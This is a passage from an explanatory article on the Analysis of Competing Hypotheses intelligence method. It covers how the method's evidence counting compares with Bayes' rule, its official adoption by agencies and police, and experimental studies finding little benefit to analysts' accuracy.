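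Counting minuses also ignores how strong the evidence is. If an attacking army had only a 3 per cent chance of showing no field hospitals, instead of 30 per cent, the probability of attack with equal priors would fall from 27 to about 4 per cent, yet attack would still have one minus. Heuer's Iraq matrix used a double minus for a very strong argument, which helps a little. Dhami and colleagues also noted that ACH does not say how unlikely an item must be before it counts as inconsistent. If the analyst had set the threshold at 70 per cent, all three hypotheses would have tied with one minus each. At 25 per cent, attack and bluff would have tied with none.

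Ignoring supporting evidence can be just as misleading. Suppose four more independent reports arrive, each with a 90 per cent chance of appearing before an attack and a 60 per cent chance under either of the other hypotheses. None of them gets a minus, so the count still favours bluff, and an analyst might delete all four at Step 4 as consistent with everything. Yet Bayes' rule with equal priors raises the probability of attack from 27 to 65 per cent. In a related point, the National Research Council noted that a government that puts its forces on alert could be planning hostilities or hoping to prevent them, and warned that analysts might miss this ambiguity unless they assessed the probabilities explicitly.

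Finally, the count treats every row as a separate piece of information. If two agencies report that there are no field hospitals, but both looked at the same photographs, the matrix may show two minuses against attack where there should be one. Bayes' rule does not automatically prevent this double counting. With equal priors, an analyst who multiplies in the second report as if it were independent will lower the probability of attack from 27 to 12 per cent. She should instead ask how likely the second report was under each hypothesis, given the first. If it was bound to repeat the first under every hypothesis, it should not change the probabilities.

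Heuer suggested that analysts might sometimes replace the pluses and minuses with numerical probabilities, recording in each cell how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. These are the figures in the border table. But he did not ask for prior probabilities or explain how to combine the numbers, so an analyst who followed his suggestion would have most of the inputs to Bayes' rule but no instruction to use it.

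The simpler method still has an advantage, because the probabilities in a real matrix would usually be guesses, and base rates require a set of past cases similar enough to the present one. An analyst who cannot justify a probability of 0.3 over 0.4 may still be confident that missing field hospitals count against an attack. Her marks are then a fairly accurate record of what she knows, as long as she does not treat their total as a probability.

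### The Indian nuclear tests

In his 2007 talk, Heuer conceded that going with the first answer the evidence seems to support saves time and "works most of the time". But he objected that it gives no protection against surprise, and his main example was India's nuclear tests of May 1998. Admiral David Jeremiah told a press conference on the failure that, shortly before the tests, American intelligence had concluded there was no indication India would test in the near term. In his 1999 chapter, Heuer argues that this confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one.

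Heuer thought that analysts using ACH would "certainly" have considered that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. They would then have had to examine India's motive and ability to hide them, and whether American intelligence could see through the concealment. The 2007 talk traces the motive to 1995 and 1996, when India did little to hide its preparations for a test and the United States discovered them and applied enough pressure to make India cancel. According to Heuer, analysts in 1998 did not question the assumption that preparations would be visible, but would have done so if they had used ACH.

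Heuer made this claim in hindsight. Nobody had filled in a matrix before the tests, and he already knew which hypothesis belonged in it. He knew the danger well, since his own book has a chapter on hindsight bias in judging intelligence reports. In step 1, a group tries to think of the possibilities, but nothing ensures that it thinks of the right one. The earlier episode does make his claim more plausible, because it had given India a reason to hide its preparations.

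Even if the analysts had listed the hypothesis, ACH might not have led them to predict the tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they put the chance of a test at 10 per cent before looking for signs of one, and the chance of seeing no signs if India was not planning a test at 95 per cent. If preparations were easy to spot, so that a planned test had only a 10 per cent chance of leaving no sign, the probability of a test would fall to about 1 per cent when none was seen. If India was good at concealment, so that a planned test had an 80 per cent chance of leaving no sign, the probability would fall only to about 9 per cent. The analysts would then have learned that the lack of signs was very weak evidence, which might have justified a more cautious report and a closer search, but they would still have thought a test unlikely.

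### Official adoption and later uses

ACH became a standard structured analytic technique, the agencies' name for a written, step-by-step method meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. The US government included it in the 2009 edition of *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for intelligence analysts, which described it as highly effective for handling large amounts of data but cited no evidence for this. The UK Ministry of Defence featured it prominently in its 2013 handbook, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*. A RAND review found that American agencies were strongly promoting structured techniques but had done little to assess whether they improved analysis.

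By 2007 the CIA was using software that guided analysts through the matrix, and the public could download it free. According to Heuer, FBI analysts liked it for organising the evidence in an investigation, while many CIA users preferred to use it to understand why they disagreed with colleagues. Two analysts who compare matrices can see whether they have different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently. Heuer invented the method and was passing on favourable reports, but a written matrix is well suited to this kind of comparison.

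The CIA had also approved money for a version that analysts in different agencies could fill in together. Heuer hoped it would expose disagreements before each office had fixed its position and bureaucratic bargaining decided the outcome. George had worried about the same kind of bargaining among a president's advisers.

British police now use a version of ACH. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, includes it in its *Intelligence management APP* (2025) among techniques for understanding and predicting threat, harm and risk. The guidance recommends a group of no more than eight analysts and warns that the method can take a lot of work on a long-standing problem. It limits hypothesis testing to closed questions about the present, whereas Heuer used his own sample matrix to assess what Iraq would do next. The College also lists a separate guidance note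 on ACH by Defence Intelligence and the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

The police version has analysts ask how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the right question for Bayes' rule. They then add up the scores, but the result depends heavily on what the scores mean. Suppose they are probabilities. A hypothesis that makes nine items 90 per cent likely and a tenth impossible would total 8.1, while a rival that makes all ten items 70 per cent likely would total 7, so the hypothesis that the evidence rules out would win. Adding works if the scores are logarithms of the probabilities, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

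ACH has also spread to computer security, where analysts try to work out who was behind an attack and what they wanted. Stirparo (2017), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, recommended it for threat intelligence because analysts there often have incomplete or deliberately misleading information. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) likewise found Heuer's methods clearly relevant to investigating attacks, especially for judging whether evidence was planted. It also describes a 2013 method for attributing attacks that uses Bayesian statistics to update the analyst's beliefs, partly to counter the biases Heuer had discussed.

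*Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) describes Cogent, a software assistant for intelligence analysts that can detect "satisficing bias" in their work. It treats confirmation bias as a separate fault and updates the analysis when the evidence changes.

Researchers have also given structured techniques to language models. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 cases from documents such as accident investigations and financial analyses, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. They also tested structured analytic skills as aids, with mixed effects that depended on the model.

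## Whether ACH improves judgment and forecasts

Heuer called the procedure a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, but hardly anyone had tested it. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment when they wrote *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). In that experiment, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, gave intelligence analysts two problems, and ACH helped them find the right answer to only one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported this as a significant advantage over less formal approaches, while Cheikes and colleagues called it a mixed result. "Mixed" is the safer description, because the experiment used only two problems, each with fewer than 20 items of evidence.

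### Sixty items of evidence

Cheikes and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation MITRE, tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias when there is a lot of evidence to read. Their 24 volunteers worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They had to judge why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa exploded in 1989. The experimenters supplied three hypotheses: the crew had rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity from friction had ignited them, or a sailor had planted a device.

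All 24 participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each round. Twelve of them, chosen at random, took a short ACH tutorial, then filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve filled in the same matrix only at the end.

The early evidence favoured ramming and the planted device, but the experimenters thought friction had the best case by the end. ACH users raised their average score for friction from 22.9 points to 31.6, while the others lowered theirs from 30.2 to 28.5. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and both groups still gave ramming the most points.

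The experimenters measured confirmation bias by correlating each person's confidence in a hypothesis with how strongly that person thought the next round of evidence supported it. A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Correlation | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| People without experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |

ACH greatly reduced the bias in people who had never worked as analysts, but it made no significant difference among experienced analysts, for whom Heuer designed it. The experienced analysts were less biased to start with, so there was less to correct. People misread evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. The bias came almost entirely from giving more weight to evidence for the hypothesis they already favored.

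The encouraging result for beginners comes from seven people who used ACH and five who did not. Each person contributed nine observations, which the statistical test treated as independent, so it probably overstated how reliable the difference was. The experiment also could not test accuracy, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

### Fifty British analysts

A later experiment used a task with a correct answer. Researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to learn ACH either before or after completing it. The analysts averaged only 14 months' experience. The team published two papers on the experiment, one in 2018 on the analysts' probability estimates and one in 2019, by Dhami and colleagues, on their written workings. Later writers often cite the papers separately, although they count as one experiment.

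The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. They also knew which of 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language, the man had, and how common each attribute was in each tribe. If the attributes are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda.

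Dividing each answer by its base rate shows how much the attributes contributed, which is a factor of about 1.5 for the Conda (46/30) and 1.6 for the Acanda (8/5). The attributes alone therefore fitted both tribes about equally well, and the Conda were clearly more likely only because their base rate was higher. This put ACH at a disadvantage, since it gives no instruction to use base rates, but real intelligence questions have base rates too.

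| Number of analysts who | Trained in ACH (25) | Untrained (25) |
|---|---|---|
| identified all 12 attributes as relevant | 23 | 17 |
| took account of diagnosticity | 20 | 8 |
| checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions | 15 | 1 |
| used the base rates | 3 | 13 |
| chose the right tribe | 9 | 8 (of 24 who answered) |

ACH changed how the analysts worked, including in several ways that Heuer wanted, but it did not help them identify the right tribe. About a third of each group chose correctly, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing.

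The ACH group's probability estimates were no better than the untrained group's. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but their sum averaged 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the ACH group. The average error for each tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, compared with 33 for numbers drawn at random. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of ACH ran from about 2 points better to 11 points worse. This makes a large benefit from ACH unlikely on this kind of task, but it does not establish that ACH did harm.

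Each analyst rated the usefulness, or diagnosticity, of the 12 attributes, and the researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical measure. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. Marking each item against every hypothesis, as Heuer advised, seems to help people see which evidence matters. But while untrained analysts who judged usefulness well were also more accurate about the tribes, those in the ACH group who did so were hardly more accurate. The researchers suggested that ACH loses the benefit at the next step, when it reduces the evidence to a few coarse scores and ignores everything in a hypothesis's favour.

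That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because most of the trained analysts did not follow the rule. Only five of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 added up evidence on both sides. Coarse scoring may have mattered more, since 20 of the 25 ended with at least two tribes tied. The experiment tested what analysts do after half a day of ACH training, not what ACH would achieve if they followed it exactly. An agency deciding whether to pay for the training probably cares more about what analysts do after it.

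### Informants and uncertain reports

In the British experiment, the analysts could trust every piece of information, which almost never happens in intelligence work. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used less certain material in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* to test whether ACH helps people reach probabilities that agree with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, who were not selected for experience as analysts, and asked them whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants, with reliability ratings.

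The participants first said what the ratings meant to them as probabilities, so that the researchers could calculate what each person ought to conclude. Suppose somebody takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent, trusts a completely reliable informant 95 per cent of the time, and trusts one of unknown reliability 55 per cent of the time. The background check says that the suspect is likely to be a street artist, the doubtful informant agrees, and the reliable one says he is a gang member. The odds that he is a street artist are then

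(0.75/0.25) × (0.55/0.45) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.19

or a probability of about 16 per cent.

People missed their own benchmark by an average of 31 percentage points, and ACH made no significant difference. They were also too cautious: the benchmarks were an average of 33 points from an even chance, but people's answers, once adjusted to add up to 100 per cent, were only 13 points from it. The six cases included three mirror-image pairs. ACH users' answers to the two halves of a pair differed by 22 points, compared with 18 for the other participants, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

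ACH users marked a report in favour of whichever hypothesis it mentioned even if they considered it no better than a coin toss, when it should have counted equally for both hypotheses. Such a report had about a third of the effect of one they considered certain. This goes directly against the purpose of the matrix. But the users had seen only a single slide of general instruction, followed by prompts at each step, and the researchers could not measure accuracy because the cases had no true answer.

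Karvetski and Mandel describe two other experiments. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In a second 2020 experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, a mistake that using a matrix encourages. Users made this mistake even more when the overlap was made obvious.

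### Do analysts have the bias?

ACH can correct confirmation bias only in people who have it. A study of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets used problems in which different ways of weighing evidence led to different answers. In an invented example, hypothesis A has six items of evidence for it and four against, while B has five for and one against. Someone who counts only the supporting evidence chooses A, while someone who weighs both sides chooses B.

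Two-thirds of the Dutch participants weighed both supporting and opposing evidence. Only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15 per cent relied on opposing evidence alone, as ACH recommends. The researchers then changed the credibility of some items to see who would change their answer. Nearly everyone who weighed both kinds of evidence changed their answer, but only a third of those who relied on opposing evidence alone did. That group had nine people, so the figure is very rough.

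The study weakens Heuer's claim that analysts notice only evidence that supports their views. It does not refute the claim, because the researchers had already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent and no participant had a favourite theory to defend. The MITRE experiment found the bias at an earlier stage, when people decided how much weight to give each item.

A companion experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university tested the layout of the matrix. Participants saw the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, or in rows, or read the same information as text. Those who saw the hypotheses in rows were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence. The ACH layout had no advantage over plain text, even though Heuer had chosen it to stop people from favouring one hypothesis. One experiment on university staff and students, with only two hypotheses, is not enough reason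 to redesign the matrix, but agencies could repeat it cheaply.

An experiment with 191 law students tested how people seek evidence, which is a separate skill from weighing it. The students read about a suspect who seemed guilty, then chose further questions to ask. Both those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him. Only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix.

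### What the experiments leave untested

John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed this research in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), published in *Intelligence and National Security*. They found seven articles describing six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may even harm it, though parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to make ACH training or use compulsory. A 2017 review had called the evidence for ACH highly credible, but it appeared before the larger experiments. Mandel helped run several of those experiments, which is a good reason for other teams to repeat them, although the MITRE team and Whitesmith also got disappointing results without him.

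Defenders of ACH can reasonably object that almost all these experiments supplied the hypotheses, which leaves Step 1, generating them, largely untested. In the British task, 48 of the 50 analysts listed all four tribes, which was easy because the instructions named them. Nobody could satisfice by stopping at the first explanation, so the experiments hardly tested whether ACH prevents the fault that Heuer considered most common. Dhami and colleagues mention two studies that did count the hypotheses people generated, and ACH users did not consistently produce more. But these studies involved only 27 junior engineers and compared ACH with two techniques that have a different main purpose.

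The short training in these studies is a weaker defence of ACH. Half a day, an email tutorial or a single slide may be too little to master the method's eight steps, and experienced users might do better. However, agencies often teach ACH in short courses like the British one, and its supporters have not shown that longer training works.

Defenders also object that real problems are much messier than the test problems. Dhami and colleagues replied that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That is a reasonable reply about how ACH combines evidence. It is less convincing about the matrix as a memory aid, because analysts should need such an aid more with hundreds of reports than with three or twelve. The MITRE task came closest to those conditions, but it had no correct answer, so accuracy could not be scored.

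Heuer also recommended ACH for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave an audit trail, which could be valuable even if ACH does not make them more accurate. The British results are mixed on whether it leaves a reliable one. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, and 24 applied the scoring rule inconsistently. A supervisor who read only the matrices would have been misled about how those nine reached their conclusions. But all 25 ACH users left enough written work for the researchers to check against their conclusions, compared with only 16 of the 25 untrained analysts. Those 16 all reached conclusions consistent with their workings.

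There is less evidence on teamwork. In a 2008 experiment that Dhami and colleagues review, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all the groups but was weaker where members started with different views. This suggests that mixed teams help, but because every group used ACH, the experiment could not measure the effect of the matrix.

### Correcting and averaging probabilities

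The 2018 paper also tested two ways to improve estimates after analysts have made them. One, coherence correction, adjusts a person's probabilities until they obey the rules of probability. The other averages the estimates of several people. Suppose two analysts judge why troops are on a border, and the evidence justifies probabilities of 10 per cent for an attack, 40 for a bluff and 50 for an exercise.

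| | Attack | Bluff | Exercise | Total | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 30 | 60 | 60 | 150 | 16.7 |
| First analyst, corrected | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 6.7 |
| Second analyst | 10 | 40 | 75 | 125 | 8.3 |
| Second analyst, corrected | 8 | 32 | 60 | 100 | 6.7 |
| Average of the corrected estimates | 14 | 36 | 50 | 100 | 2.7 |

The correction divides each of an analyst's figures by their total. This removes the excess but keeps the order of the hypotheses, so it cannot help an analyst who has ranked the wrong hypothesis first. Averaging helps in this example because one analyst puts exercise too low and the other too high, but it would not have removed a mistake that both had made.

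The researchers mainly used a slightly different correction, which replaces each analyst's probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100 per cent. It reduced the British analysts' average error by 35 per cent, from 23 points to 15. It helped the ACH group more, because their totals had been further from 100, and left the two groups almost equally accurate. Averaging all 50 corrected estimates reduced the error to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original figure. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining the estimates of the first two or three people.

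These gains are less impressive than they look. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have had an average error of 13.5 points, which is lower than the typical analyst's error even after correction. Averaging random numbers also brings the estimate for each tribe close to 25 per cent, and the researchers found that this reduced error about as much as averaging the analysts' estimates did. But the average of all 50 analysts' estimates was more accurate than giving each tribe 25 per cent, and larger groups were better at ranking the tribes in the right order, an improvement that did not occur when random numbers were averaged. Individual analysts therefore had some real knowledge, which averaging made easier to see.

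An agency could average its analysts' estimates after they use ACH, but using ACH first may make the average less accurate. Karvetski and Mandel report that in the second 2020 experiment, averages of people's estimates were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the gap grew with group size. One possible reason is that a shared procedure leads people to make the same mistakes, such as ignoring base rates, which averaging does not cancel out.

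### Forecasts of real events

Most of this research tested judgments about existing facts, such as a man's tribe or a suspect's identity. *Reduce Bias In Analysis* (2014), a post on the intelligence blog Sources and Methods, describes a test of ACH on a real forecast. Two weeks before a presidential election in Honduras, 115 intelligence students spent about an hour researching who would win. Of those who did not use ACH, 79 per cent forecast correctly. Among those who did, the figure was 65 per cent for students given 20 minutes of training in how to weigh evidence, 53 per cent for those using a version without weights, and 45 per cent for those who could assign weights but had no such training. Only the difference between the 79 and 45 per cent groups was statistically significant.

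The last group was also the least biased on two of the three kinds of bias that a later test measured. *Reduce Bias In Analysis* cites a similar experiment by Drew Brasfield in 2009, in which ACH significantly reduced bias, but the ACH group's forecasts were only slightly better and the difference was not significant. Reducing bias may therefore do little for accuracy, although both experiments used students. The Honduran experiment is an especially weak measure of forecasting skill because the students forecast only one outcome. If one group happened to lean towards the eventual winner for poor reasons, all its members would have looked skilful.

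Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by scoring people on many events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, an article with nearly the same title as Heuer's book, covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, and cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness were among the main predictors of accuracy. American agencies have also run a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts trade on the likelihood of events. Its forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis on the same questions. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from pooling opinions, because conventional reports also combine several people's opinions through review by colleagues and managers.

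None of these results compares ACH with another method. The 2026 experiment in which structured analytic skills had mixed effects on language models also doesn't show whether ACH improves forecasts, because the models gave hypotheses about existing cases instead of forecasts. Direct tests of ACH on real forecasts remain few and weak. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to work with or without ACH, have them write their own hypotheses, and score their forecasts of many events.
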